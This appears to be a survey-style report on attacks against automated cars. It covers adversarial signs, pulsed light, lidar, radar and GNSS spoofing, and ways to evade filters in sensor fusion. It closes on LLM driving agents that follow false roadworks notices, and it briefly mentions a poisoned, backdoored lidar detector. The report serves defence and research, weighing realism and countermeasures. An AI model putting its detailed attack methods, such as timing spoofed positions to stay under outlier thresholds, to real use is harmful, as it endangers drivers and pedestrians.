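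Part of the explanation may be that many cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models kept the sign in memory until they passed its position. A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because the car will store it after a single detection, whereas an appearing attack needs to cause only one false detection.

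Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. A sticker that hides the sign 90% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰ chance, or about 35%, of hiding it every time. A fake sign that fools the software only 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ chance, or about 65%, of fooling it at least once. Successive camera frames are not independent, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to allow for memory, some success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

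Memory cannot explain every failed attack, however, because the one car without it resisted all of them and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Some attacks must also have failed because the stickers' effect on research networks did not carry over to the cars' own software.

Ma and colleagues, two of whom worked on that study, then tested appearing attacks. They generated pictures that resembled graffiti or advertising and printed them as posters 60 cm across. Two commercial cars drove past the posters on a sunny afternoon. The poster was either ahead of the car or off to one side, with ten runs for each arrangement. The researchers drove each car away between runs to clear its memory.

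| | Hiding real signs | Making false signs appear |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Wang and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
| Commercial cars | Four models | Two models |
| Signs | STOP; 25 mph limit | 5 km/h limit; Children Crossing |
| Attempts | 3 per combination | 10 per arrangement |
| Overall success | 6.7% | 97% |

Memory helps the second kind of attack, but the new pictures were also better at fooling software they weren't designed for. In a digital comparison, an older attack worked on 98.6% of images with the network it was designed for, but averaged 17% across eight networks. The new attack averaged 82.7% and also worked from further away. In ten simulated runs, a car stopped for the new false STOP sign every time, but never for the older ones, which its software recognised too late to affect its driving.

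In outdoor tests at distances of up to 30 metres, with a camera set up like those in Baidu's Apollo driving system, the false STOP sign fooled the research software in 85.4% of frames on sunny days but only 47.8% at night. The false speed limit worked in more than 96% of frames even at night. The pictures were not very well disguised, as only 41% of people surveyed thought them likely to appear in daily life.

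Of three filters that search for suspicious patches, the most effective reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but with it switched on, the software detected only 4% of genuine signs. Another preserved 97% of genuine detections, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time.

Both studies of commercial cars recorded what appeared on the display. They did not test whether a car would slow to 5 km/h, and a car that also takes speed limits from a map might reject that limit. If a car accepted it, the car's reasoning agent would receive a false limit much like the one in the V2X example, even though no one had sent a message.

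### Pulsed light

Light can corrupt a whole image. A single exposure often cannot capture both oncoming headlights and a dark verge, so many cameras use high-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging, which merges several exposures taken in quick succession. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in dark areas, but they merge well only if the lighting stays the same throughout.

In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke this condition with a pulsed light that reached some exposures more than others. They did not need to know how the camera merged its exposures or synchronise the light exactly with it. Compared with steady light of equal measured brightness, the pulses darkened half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and about a third of those from a home security camera by at least 80%. Some other cameras produced brighter images instead. The pulses also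 darkened 27% of the frames from a camera that was not using HDR by at least 50%, so the merging of exposures does not explain the whole effect.

The vehicle test used OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, in a parked car with the pulsed light 3 metres directly ahead of the camera. In 23% of frames, the part of the image containing a traffic cone became at least 50% darker. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot normally displayed a red path when an object blocked the way, but it displayed no path under the pulsed light. Because the car was not moving and Domeke and colleagues did not observe the software's internal detections or plans, the test does not establish that the light would cause a driving failure.

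The attack also needs darkness and a short distance. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it stayed below about 8% even at the closest settings. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds, so a roadside light has little time to work. A light on a vehicle just ahead could stay within range for longer.

Domeke and colleagues propose that a camera check its set of exposures before merging them and discard any whose brightness doesn't fit the others. In simulated night scenes, their method found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and cut the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. The test corrupted only the longest of three exposures, which made the task easier. The prototype took 109 milliseconds per set, so a camera that produces 20 images a second would need a much faster version.

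### Striped patterns and light-bending film

To estimate distance with stereo cameras, software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it shifts sideways between them. If *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the cameras and *d* the shift in pixels, the distance is *fB/d*. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, a shift of 20 pixels means the object is 15 metres away.

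The calculation depends on matching the right points. On a striped surface, the stripes look alike, so the software may match a stripe in one image with its neighbour in the other. If the stripes are 10 pixels apart, the measured shift could become 30 pixels instead of 20, and the object would appear 10 metres away. An error in the opposite direction would put it at 30 metres.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made part of the vehicle appear closer to the perception system behind it, enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. In simulations and tests with a real vehicle at a closed site, the researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI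 models. The university's announcement gives no distances, speeds or success rates, so it is better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often it happens.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. Carmakers therefore have a safety reason to fix it even if they think sabotage is unlikely. The team changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong distance. They also modified the AI models.

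Another attack changes the direction from which light reaches the sensor. To place objects on the road, a car has to know which way its cameras and lidar point. Calipari, Kühr and colleagues used a film that bends light by a fixed angle, and tested it in simulation, in the laboratory and on an autonomous research vehicle (abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions*, 2026). A 20° shift disrupted camera-based lane detection and the lidar-based estimate of the car's own motion, which could send the car into the opposite lane.

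The detection software's confidence scores for the objects in view barely fell when their apparent positions changed, so a check based on those scores would be of little use. An error of 20° makes an object 20 metres away appear about 7 metres to the side of its true position, roughly the width of two lanes. The researchers suggest looking for optical traces of the film and for inconsistencies in the scene, such as a lane that does not fit the surrounding road. The attacker has to get the film in front of the sensor, which is probably easiest when the car is parked.

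### Lidar

A lidar calculates the distance to each point by multiplying the speed of light by half the time its pulse takes to return. A reflection that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from about 30 metres away. If an attacker's pulse reaches the receiver after 133 nanoseconds and the lidar processes it as the reflection, the point appears to be about 20 metres away.

One false point is rarely enough to create a ghost object. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that simply replaying false points produced no obstacles in Apollo. The attack supplied far fewer points, across a much narrower angle, than a real vehicle about 7 metres away reflected. Attack equipment has improved since then, but *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on attacks against cars, drones and ground robots, still describes creating ghosts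 within 5 metres of a car as difficult when the car has a modern lidar and a robust detector.

They think a moving ghost at medium distance is more practical. If the attacker sustains it over several scans, the car may brake hard because its software predicts that the ghost will cross its path. An earlier survey, also called *SoK* (2022), mentions that a ghost at a junction could keep a car waiting at a green light. Both are nuisances, but either can cause a collision when other traffic is close behind.

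Removing a real object from a lidar's view can be more dangerous than adding a fake one, because the car has no reason to brake. The attacker's laser overwrites the genuine reflections, so the points belonging to a vehicle or pedestrian disappear. Some newer lidars vary their pulses to recognise their own reflections, a defence called pulse fingerprinting. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) presents a removal attack that can work even against these lidars.

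Earlier demonstrations of laser attacks on lidar used cars travelling at no more than 5 km/h, because it is hard to keep a laser on a small, fast-moving sensor. Sato and colleagues built a system that finds and tracks the lidar on a moving car and aims the laser automatically, to make attacks possible at high speed and from far away. The need to aim by hand is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss the threat.

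The researchers ran their removal test with complete driving software at a much lower speed to avoid damage. A small research vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, travelled at 5 km/h on a private road at night. The test shows how one driving system reacts when an object vanishes, but a commercial car with several lidars, cameras and radar might react differently.

Lidar also helps a car work out where it is by matching each scan with earlier scans or a map. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) report in *D-SLAMSpoof* that conventional false points often fail to disrupt this matching in cities and indoors, where walls and other features provide plenty of genuine data. Their attack succeeds more often there because it varies the shape and timing of the false points to suit the way the software matches scans. As a defence, they compared the lidar-based estimate with the movement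 measured by the car's inertial sensors, which a laser does not affect. This detected the attack and reduced the error in the car's estimated position.

A mirror can deceive a lidar without any false pulses. The lidar calculates positions as if light travelled straight to an object and straight back, so a reflection can make a real object appear in empty space. A mirror in another position deflects the pulses away from an obstacle, so the lidar records no points from it. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) and a 2026 version in the USENIX programme examined both effects on a vehicle running Autoware. The mirror images led to emergency braking and collisions between following vehicles. A mirror of 0.18 square metres, about 42 cm on each side, was enough for the software to label the false object a vehicle with 74% confidence.

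Pulse fingerprinting cannot detect a mirror, because the returning light came from the lidar itself. A mirror also needs no power, tracking or timing, but its distance, angle and size must be right, so a fixed mirror would affect a car only along part of its route.

Attackers may be able to target a lidar with electromagnetic interference instead of light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) investigates interference that disturbs a lidar's receiving circuit, its internal monitoring sensors and the mechanism that steers its beam. Filtering the incoming light would not protect these parts from this interference.

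### Radar

Radar measures the distance, direction and relative speed of objects from the radio waves they reflect. Most car radars transmit a signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time a reflection returns, the outgoing frequency has increased, and the difference between the two frequencies indicates how long the signal took to return. The object's motion also shifts the frequency, so the radar compares several reflections to separate speed from distance.

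An attacker can create a false echo, which the radar registers as an object, by transmitting a matching signal with a suitable delay. Changing the delay makes the false object appear nearer or further away, and changing the frequency alters its apparent speed. The signal has to match the radar's own closely, and designers can make this harder by varying the radar's signal. A poor match mostly adds noise, which may still jam the radar by hiding weak reflections from real objects.

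As with a ghost vehicle in V2X messages, the echo's distance and speed must be consistent over time, or tracking software may reject it. A careful attacker can keep them consistent, but must still place the ghost where the camera and lidar do not clearly show empty road.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues list radar jamming as one form of interference that can mislead part of a vehicle's software. They stress that a sensor error matters only if it passes through sensor fusion and the later stages and changes how the vehicle moves. A test that only produces a convincing false echo on the radar is therefore weaker evidence of a successful attack than one in which the car brakes in response.

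Radar is a useful check because the camera and lidar attacks described above mostly don't affect it. If pulsed light hides a stopped vehicle from the camera, radar may still detect it. However, Domeke and colleagues point out that radar and lidar may be unable to determine what a sign says, what colour a traffic light is or where the lane markings are. A car with five forward-facing sensors could therefore still depend on one camera for the speed limit.

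### Satellite positioning

A satellite positioning receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Three would be enough if the receiver's clock were perfect, but it also has to correct its clock error. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so small timing errors produce large position errors. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and the format of the basic civilian ones is public. A nearby transmitter can therefore replace them with stronger counterfeits if the receiver can't reliably authenticate the signals it receives.

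Counterfeit satellite signals make the receiver report a false position or time. A sudden jump of several hundred metres would be easy to notice, so an attacker would probably start close to the true position and move away gradually. According to *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), an autonomous vehicle that follows false positions can leave its intended route.

Whether the car would also leave its lane depends on how much it relies on the satellite receiver. Zhang, Luo and colleagues explain that self-driving cars need to know their position to within a lane, so they combine several sensors. If the satellite position drifted sideways at half a metre per second, it would be wrong by a lane's width after seven seconds. Meanwhile, the camera could still show the car in its lane, and the inertial sensors would record no sideways movement.

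A smaller position error could still mislead a reasoning agent. If a motorway and a service road run side by side, a false position could make the car look up the speed limit for the wrong road. The agent might then propose a lower speed even though the steering software, which follows the lane markings, was working correctly.

Research on drones suggests how a small positioning error can escape detection. In the USENIX programme, Asif, Veksler and colleagues describe tests that connected real flight-control hardware to a simulation. By altering GPS data, they moved a single drone's landing point by up to about 11 metres without raising an alarm more than 96% of the time. Their attacker changed the data stream directly, without having to broadcast counterfeit signals. A car can also check its reported position against lane markings and the road surface, so these distances do not apply to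 cars.

An attacker can also mislead an agent with false positions without interfering with any car's receiver. Navigation services estimate congestion from the positions phones report, and an attacker can mount a Sybil attack by inventing phones that appear stuck in traffic. An agent that consults such a service could then propose an unnecessary detour. Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues, in the same programme, checked these reports against more than 200 street cameras in New York. Their system detected 91.5% of the moderate attacks they added to the data.

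### The dispute over realism

Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from these experiments about danger on the road. Sceptics note that lasers and pulsed lights need a clear line of sight, and that the attacker often has to aim at a small sensor on a moving car or match the sensor's timing. The test results also come disproportionately from setups that favour the attacker, such as a parked car with a light 3 metres ahead. Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that deceiving one component does not guarantee harm, and the 6.7% success rate against commercial sign recognition supports their argument.

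These attacks are concerning because attackers can choose the place, the weather and the sensor, while a carmaker has to protect every sensor in all conditions. Posters and mirrors require no timing once they are in place, and a poster can affect every car that passes. Automatic aiming has also made laser attacks easier. Adding sensors helps only if they can confirm the same fact. Three lidars might protect a car against a ghost vehicle, but they cannot check the colour of a traffic light.

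The attacks vary too much in difficulty for either side's argument to apply to all of them. The evidence on commercial cars is strongest for false signs, but it covers only what the display shows. There is better evidence that mirrors and lidar removal affect driving software, but it comes from research vehicles and controlled conditions. Pulsed light has so far caused neither a wrong manoeuvre nor a failure at speed. A carmaker would have good reason to start with false signs and repeated patterns, because false signs work on products already on sale and repeated patterns occur without an attacker.

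There is little evidence that criminals use such methods. In a keynote at VehicleSec in August 2026, Stefan Savage of the University of California, San Diego, contrasted fifteen years of demonstrated vehicle hacks with the scarcity of similar attacks outside research. André Weimerskirch of the security company Block Harbor told the same conference that confirmed security incidents remain largely limited to vehicle theft and chip tuning, which means altering a car's software to change its performance. The abstracts of the two talks, published by USENIX, contain no confirmed case of someone deliberately deceiving an automated car's sensors on a public road.

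Both speakers were discussing vehicle security in general. Attacks on sensors may be harder to confirm than theft, because a car that brakes for an object that isn't there may leave a record that looks like an ordinary perception error. To identify an attack, investigators would need the raw sensor data and perhaps also the mirror or poster used to fool the sensors. Savage points to motive, since some kinds of attack reward criminals better than others. Criminals can make money from theft, but usually not from making a stranger's car brake. Weimerskirch warned that AI may reduce the skill and money an attack requires, which could make it worthwhile to attack targets that have so far been ignored.

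## How fusion and the car's own network turn false data into an accepted scene

A false sensor reading or radio message affects the reasoning agent only if it passes fusion. Fusion rejects most isolated false readings because another sensor contradicts them or they do not fit what the car measured a moment earlier. It is much less effective against small, persistent errors. An attacker with access to the car's software or internal network can corrupt the car's estimate of its surroundings even when the sensors have measured the road correctly.

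### Matching readings to objects

Before the software can combine two readings, it must determine whether they come from the same object, a step called association. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) distinguishes two fusion designs. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detection software, and the car then matches the results. In early fusion, the car first merges raw or lightly processed data, then looks for objects in the combined data.

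Late fusion typically draws a box around each object and matches a lidar box with a camera box if they overlap enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of equal height are each 100 pixels wide and one is offset sideways by 25 pixels, they share 75 pixels of a total width of 125, which gives a score of 0.6. With an offset of 50 pixels, the score falls to 0.33. If the threshold is 0.5, the software matches the first pair but not the second. An attacker can therefore shift an object slightly in one sensor's data without breaking the match.

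Fusion designs differ in how they treat an object that only one sensor detects. A car that accepts a detection from any single sensor is easier to fool with a ghost object, while a car that needs two sensors to agree is easier to fool by hiding a real object from one of them. Zhang, Luo and colleagues give the example of an attacker who removes an object from the lidar data while the camera still detects it. The attack fails if the car accepts the camera's detection alone.

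Some attacks get around this by misleading both sensors, for instance with a physical object shaped so that neither camera nor lidar software detects it. Another attack changes only the lidar data. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so a false lidar object in front of or behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight, can match the car's image. Khan, Islam and Hasan also simulated an attack that combined infrared light with false lidar points. It produced ghost objects with high confidence scores, but the demonstration was entirely digital.

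Sensors that seem independent may also share an input. A car at motorway speed moves about 3 metres during one lidar scan. Software corrects the scan's points for this movement, sometimes using satellite positioning, so false satellite signals can also distort the lidar data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues doubt that the published version of this attack is practical, because the attacker would need to see the victim's lidar image.

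Researchers have rarely tested attacks against fusion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or positioning and found that only 4 of the evaluations included fusion. The success rates of the other 55 may not carry over to a car that combines data from its sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan found the same imbalance in the 48 studies they reviewed.

### Filtering and the outlier test

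After matching a reading, the software has to decide how much weight to give it. For the car's own position, most systems use a Kalman filter. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) found Kalman filters in 14 of 18 recent papers on fused positioning. The filter repeatedly predicts the car's new position from the previous one and the car's measured motion. When a position reading arrives from the satellite receiver or the lidar, the filter moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the reading.

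That fraction is the gain. In one dimension it equals *P*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and *R* is the variance of the reading. A reading therefore has more influence when the prediction is uncertain or the reading appears precise.

An outlier test protects the filter from wild readings. If *z* is the reading and *x* the prediction, the filter accepts the reading when

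(*z* − *x*)² / (*P* + *R*) < 3.84.

The left side is the squared distance between the reading and the filter's prediction, divided by the filter's predicted variance. If the filter's assumptions about errors are correct, 95% of readings that haven't been tampered with pass.

Suppose *P* is 0.2 and *R* is 0.8 square metres. The expected variance is then 1 square metre and the gain is 0.2. A false reading 20 metres away scores 400, and the filter rejects it. A false reading just under 1.96 metres away passes, because 1.96² is about 3.84. It moves the estimate by about 0.39 metres. If the false source keeps its readings that far ahead of the estimate and nothing corrects the error, ten readings in a row pass the test and shift the estimate by about 3.9 metres, more than the width of a typical lane.

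Correct readings from another sensor normally prevent this. Baidu's Apollo takes in one satellite position and five lidar positions per second. If each lidar reading also has a gain of 0.2, it removes a fifth of the remaining error, so five readings leave about a third of it (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The error in the example would then level off at about 0.6 metres.

The same test can also make the filter reject correct readings. Without corrections, the estimate in the example is about 2.35 metres from the true position after six false updates. An error-free lidar reading with the same expected variance would then score about 5.5, so the filter would reject it as an outlier while still accepting the false satellite positions. A real filter recalculates its variances and gain at every step, so the numbers would differ.

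### Satellite spoofing against fused positioning

Shen, Won and colleagues found this failure in Apollo. They took a four-minute recording of real driving and searched for the most damaging sequences of ten false satellite positions. On a local road, an error of about 0.9 metres is enough to put a car off the road, and about 2.4 metres puts it in the oncoming lane. In 76% of cases, even the worst sequence produced an error of less than 0.9 metres, because the lidar corrected each small shift before the next false position arrived. In artificial data without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 centimetres.

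In 14% of cases, however, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially, because the filter had started to reject the lidar data as the outlier. Shen, Won and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It occurred mainly when the filter's and the lidar's estimates of the car's position were both uncertain, which gave the satellite receiver more weight.

An attacker cannot see inside the filter to find these moments, so the researchers' attack, FusionRipper, begins with a small constant error while the attacker follows the car and watches how it moves. When the car starts to drift, the attacker increases the error rapidly. The car drifts in the opposite direction to the false position. If the estimate is too far to the right, the steering software moves the car left, toward what it calculates as the middle of the lane.

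FusionRipper remains the standard comparison for later work. *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) challenged its finding that the car's motion has little effect on the attack. In their analysis, the filter relied more on the satellite position as the car accelerated, and errors were larger at higher cruising speeds. They timed an attack for periods of acceleration or steady cruising and compared it with FusionRipper.

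| Attack and conditions | Tested by | Car leaves the road | Car enters the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper, best settings for each of six recordings | Shen, Won and colleagues | At least 97% | At least 91.3% |
| FusionRipper, settings chosen in advance | Shen, Won and colleagues | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| FusionRipper, random starting points | Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | 59.5% | 45.5% |
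| Attack timed to the car's motion | Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | 82.0% | 73.5% |

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested FusionRipper on different recordings and added large errors to the false signals to imitate an imprecise attacker, so its lower scores in their later study do not mean that Apollo had become safer. The last two rows give the fairest comparison because both attacks faced the same conditions.

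They also tested a small autonomous vehicle running Apollo, and it hit the kerb. For legal reasons they simulated the false satellite signals instead of broadcasting them. The vehicle could not exceed 4.5 metres per second (about 16 km/h), so the test is weak evidence about attacks at motorway speeds.

### Detecting a slow drift

As a defence, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues suggest comparing the satellite position directly with the lidar position, because a monitor that checks only the filter's internal state may miss an error that builds up gradually. However, this comparison depends on the lidar position being correct. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that, in tests on ground vehicles, false laser returns caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in all three lidar positioning methods examined.

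*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses the lane markings instead. A camera can measure how far the car is from the middle of its lane without knowing where the car is on the map. If the fused position disagrees with the camera, the system raises an alarm and stops the car within the lane. During the stop, it gives less weight to whichever of the two is pushing the car sideways harder.

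On recorded drives, the system detected every FusionRipper attack before the car touched the lane boundary and raised no false alarms. It also safely stopped a full-size test vehicle. A method adapted from drones, which checks the position against the vehicle's expected motion, did little better than guessing. Drones and small robots are easier to model than cars, and a car can leave its lane after a sideways error of less than half a metre.

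Lane markings are missing at many junctions, but an attacker using FusionRipper cannot choose where the filter will become vulnerable. Of 1,813 attack starting points that Shen, Luo and colleagues examined, only 15 led to a successful attack on a stretch without markings. Their study did not consider an attacker who misleads the positioning system and the lane camera at once.

Other detectors add up evidence over time. Suppose a false satellite position moves sideways by 0.3 metres a second relative to the car's measured motion, and ordinary errors in each one-second comparison are typically also about 0.3 metres. No single second looks suspicious, but after nine seconds the differences add up to 2.7 metres, while independent ordinary errors would typically add up to only 0.9 metres (0.3 × √9). The attack is now easy to see, but the satellite position is already wrong by most of a lane. A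 useful detector has to raise the alarm before the fused position has moved too far.

Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, train a neural network to detect gradual spoofing of satellite positions. It compares the movement those positions imply with the movement measured on board, using only past and current data. On one dataset, it detected both labelled attacks within four measurements of their start, but two attacks are too few to establish a detection rate. A companion paper, *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026), argues that a detector must look for persistent inconsistencies as well as sudden jumps.

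Both papers compare numerical readings with each other. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) argues that this may not be enough, because attacks such as FusionRipper can make the fused readings agree. Its detector uses a vision-language model to compare the manoeuvre implied by the satellite data, such as a turn, with the camera view and the car's own readings. This could expose a false turn, but a sideways drift of a few centimetres a second would be much harder to see in the images.

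### Tracking, prediction and a camouflaged car

The software that tracks other road users usually accepts a new object only after several detections, which suppresses brief errors. Suppose it requires three detections in five frames. A false object that appears in each frame with a probability of 10% would pass less than 1% of the time. At 60%, it would pass about 68% of the time, and at 90%, about 99%.

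Tracking can therefore make a frequent error more convincing than it was in the individual frames, an effect that Zhang, Luo and colleagues include among their rules for tracing errors through a car's software. An intermittent false detection can become a continuous track, and prediction software then projects any apparent movement forward, as with a moving lidar ghost.

In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced such movement with a fixed camouflage pattern, added digitally to a vehicle's bodywork. As another car approaches or passes, its cameras view the pattern from a changing angle, and the detection software places the vehicle a little further from its true position in each frame. The vehicle seems to be cutting in, although it is parked or staying in its lane.

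Ju and colleagues used 220 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. They ran three camera-based detectors on the scenes and fed the output to two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software. In the main tests, they optimised the pattern on some scenes and tried it on others. The average position error grew from 0.12 metres in the first frame to 0.29 in the second and 0.52 in the third. The largest average for any combination of detector and vehicle type was 0.70 metres.

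Prediction made these errors several times larger. A vehicle that appears to move 0.4 metres sideways in one second could move another 1.2 metres in the next three seconds if its sideways speed stays constant. In the experiments, the predicted path was wrong by about 3 metres on average and came within about 1.5 metres of the victim's planned path. The planner braked hard in 55.3% of cases with one set of software and 62.2% with the other. The study counted any deceleration of at least 3 metres per second squared as hard braking, a threshold well below the deceleration of an emergency stop.

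The highest success rate, 87.5%, came from only eight scenes, and Ju and colleagues had optimised the pattern on those same eight. It is therefore weaker evidence of how the attack would work on an unfamiliar road than the averages from the main tests.

The attack causes more hard braking when the position error grows steadily from frame to frame. When the researchers stopped optimising for steady growth, the final error was still 0.51 metres, but the rate of hard braking with the first set of software fell from 57.5% to 26.7%. Another version with a smaller final error of 0.43 metres caused hard braking in 46.7% of cases. A detector that checks only for large position errors would therefore miss part of what makes the attack work.

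The pattern worked on other types of vehicle but poorly on detectors it was not designed for, where the largest final error was 0.13 metres. An attacker would therefore need access to the car's own detection model or a very similar one. Ju and colleagues did not paint the pattern on a real vehicle, and they did not include lidar or radar, which might have shown that the vehicle was not moving sideways.

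### Tampered fusion software

An attacker who can change the fusion software can falsify the scene summary without getting a false reading past the software's tests. Eslami and Yu list three ways to make such a change: a tampered update, altered neural-network weights, and an insider who modifies the code. The raw sensor data would look normal unless someone compared it with the scene summary.

Altering one setting could have a large effect. In the earlier example, the filter assumed a variance of 0.8 square metres for each satellite reading and had a gain of 0.2. If an attacker reduced the assumed variance to 0.05, the gain would rise to 0.8, although the satellite receiver would be no more accurate. The outlier test would become stricter, rejecting errors of more than about 0.98 metres. But an error just below that limit would move the estimate by about 0.78 metres, twice the largest shift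 an accepted error could cause before.

Altered weights are harder to find because a neural network has no single number labelled "trust in the satellite receiver". Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a related attack in which an attacker poisons a lidar detector's training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen. The detector could perform normally in a carmaker's tests. A digital signature on the update would not help if the attacker had altered the model before the carmaker signed it.

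### False signals on the internal network

The car's computers exchange speed, braking and steering data over an internal network, which in many vehicles is a controller area network (CAN). A false value on this network can affect both the agent and the fusion software. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres behind another vehicle. The gap is one second, but if the network reports a speed of 15 metres per second, the agent calculates a gap of two seconds and has no reason to slow down.

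False speeds can also make a filter reject accurate readings. If a positioning system relies on wheel speed and receives a value of 18 metres per second from the network instead of the true 20, the predicted position falls 2 metres behind the car after one second. An accurate satellite reading would then be just outside the 1.96-metre limit in the earlier example, so the car would discard the reading that could have corrected the error.

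Eslami and Yu expect such errors to spread to the Personal Agent, which might change the user's comfort settings in response to misreported performance. They also note that the false signals can agree with one another. If the speed, acceleration and braking state all indicate the same imaginary slowdown, comparing them will not expose it.

Manufacturers are preparing to adopt CAN XL, a faster version of the network, to handle the larger volumes of data in newer cars. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven previously unknown flaws in the standard, along with every known weakness of the older versions. The researchers confirmed the flaws in commercial hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test network that imitates a car's.

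An attacker who controls one computer on the network could intercept and replace messages from others, or take a chosen computer offline. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar ones on the original CAN. The attacker could also send different information to different systems, so the agent and the control software might receive different speeds for the same moment. Both speeds would be plausible, so only comparing them would reveal the conflict.

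The attacker must already control a computer inside the car to carry out these attacks, and CAN XL does not provide that access. Few production vehicles use the standard yet, so there is still time to change it. One manufacturer has released a fix for its hardware. Georgia Tech researchers proposed changes to the network's rules and recommended message authentication and software that detects unusual activity. As with signatures on V2X messages, authentication would not stop a compromised brake computer with a valid key from sending false brake data.

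### What the scene summary leaves out

The fusion software may have evidence that something is wrong but not pass it on to the agent. Eslami and Yu warn that one dominant sensor can produce a coherent but false scene summary even when other sensors disagree. If the lidar data contains a vehicle and the camera image shows an empty road, the software has to choose between them, and a summary that reads "vehicle ahead, 20 metres" omits the disagreement.

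Averaging can hide smaller disagreements. Suppose a camera estimates that a vehicle is 46 metres away, with a variance of 4 square metres, and the lidar measures 50 metres, with a variance of 1. The difference passes the outlier test because its square, 16, divided by the sum of the variances, 5, is only 3.2. The standard weighting gives the lidar four times the camera's influence, so the combined distance is 49.2 metres with a variance of 0.8.

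The variance would also be 0.8 if both sensors had measured exactly 49.2 metres, because it depends on how precise the software assumes the sensors are, not on how well their readings agree. Giving the agent the variance as well as the distance would therefore still not reveal that the sensors had differed by 4 metres. Software then discards most of the remaining information when it turns the estimate into a short description.

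| Data available to fusion | Entry in the scene summary |
|---|---|
| Camera 49.2 m, lidar 49.2 m | Vehicle ahead, 49 m |
| Camera 46 m, lidar 50 m | Vehicle ahead, 49 m |
| A V2X message reporting a vehicle at 49 m, with no sensor view of the place | Vehicle ahead, 49 m |

Predictions lose information in the same way. Software may calculate a 55% chance that a neighbouring vehicle will change lanes, but the summary may contain only "vehicle merging from the right". In the camouflage attack, this would present a half-metre drift as a definite manoeuvre.

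The last row of the table shows that the summary omits provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from. With provenance, the agent could identify when a single radio message was the only evidence for the vehicle ahead. It could then slow down gently and wait for the car's own sensors to confirm the report. Without provenance, the agent has the same reason to brake whether two sensors measured the vehicle or a stranger faked it with a radio message.

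## Agents that reason over scene summaries and other vehicles' messages

When a scene summary contains a plausible false entry that nothing else contradicts, even careful reasoning produces a plan that is coherent but based on false information about the road. The agent may then explain the plan to the user, pass it to other agents, or store the false information for later trips. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes of its own, but it can detect a false entry only if it has evidence against it.

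### The false speed limit

Eslami and Yu tested the false roadworks notice, which cut the limit from 80 to 40 km/h, with Llama 3.1 acting as the Driving Strategy Agent. They gave it descriptions of four roads (a highway, an arterial road, a ring road and a residential street) with false information from roadside infrastructure added. The agent's target speed fell on all four roads, from about 90 to 36 km/h in one case and from 90 to 54 in another. On the residential street, where the false text mentioned "community initiatives", it fell from 45 to 9 km/h. Neither the Personal Agent nor the safety check flagged a problem.

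Four cases with one model are a very small sample. The paper reports no repeated runs, although a language model can give different answers to the same question.

A more basic problem is that slowing down is the correct response to a genuine notice. The agent had no way to tell the false notice from a real one, so the experiment mostly measured whether it obeys speed limits. A more informative test would give the agent the same notice along with evidence against it, such as a camera reading of an 80 km/h sign or other traffic passing at 80, and check whether it still slowed down as much.

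The residential result looks more like a fault in the agent, because 9 km/h is about jogging pace. However, the three reported speeds are 40%, 60% and 20% of the original ones, so the false text may have asked for specific reductions. The paper doesn't give the full wording of the notices, so it is unclear whether the agent overreacted or did what they asked.

### How one false entry affects later decisions

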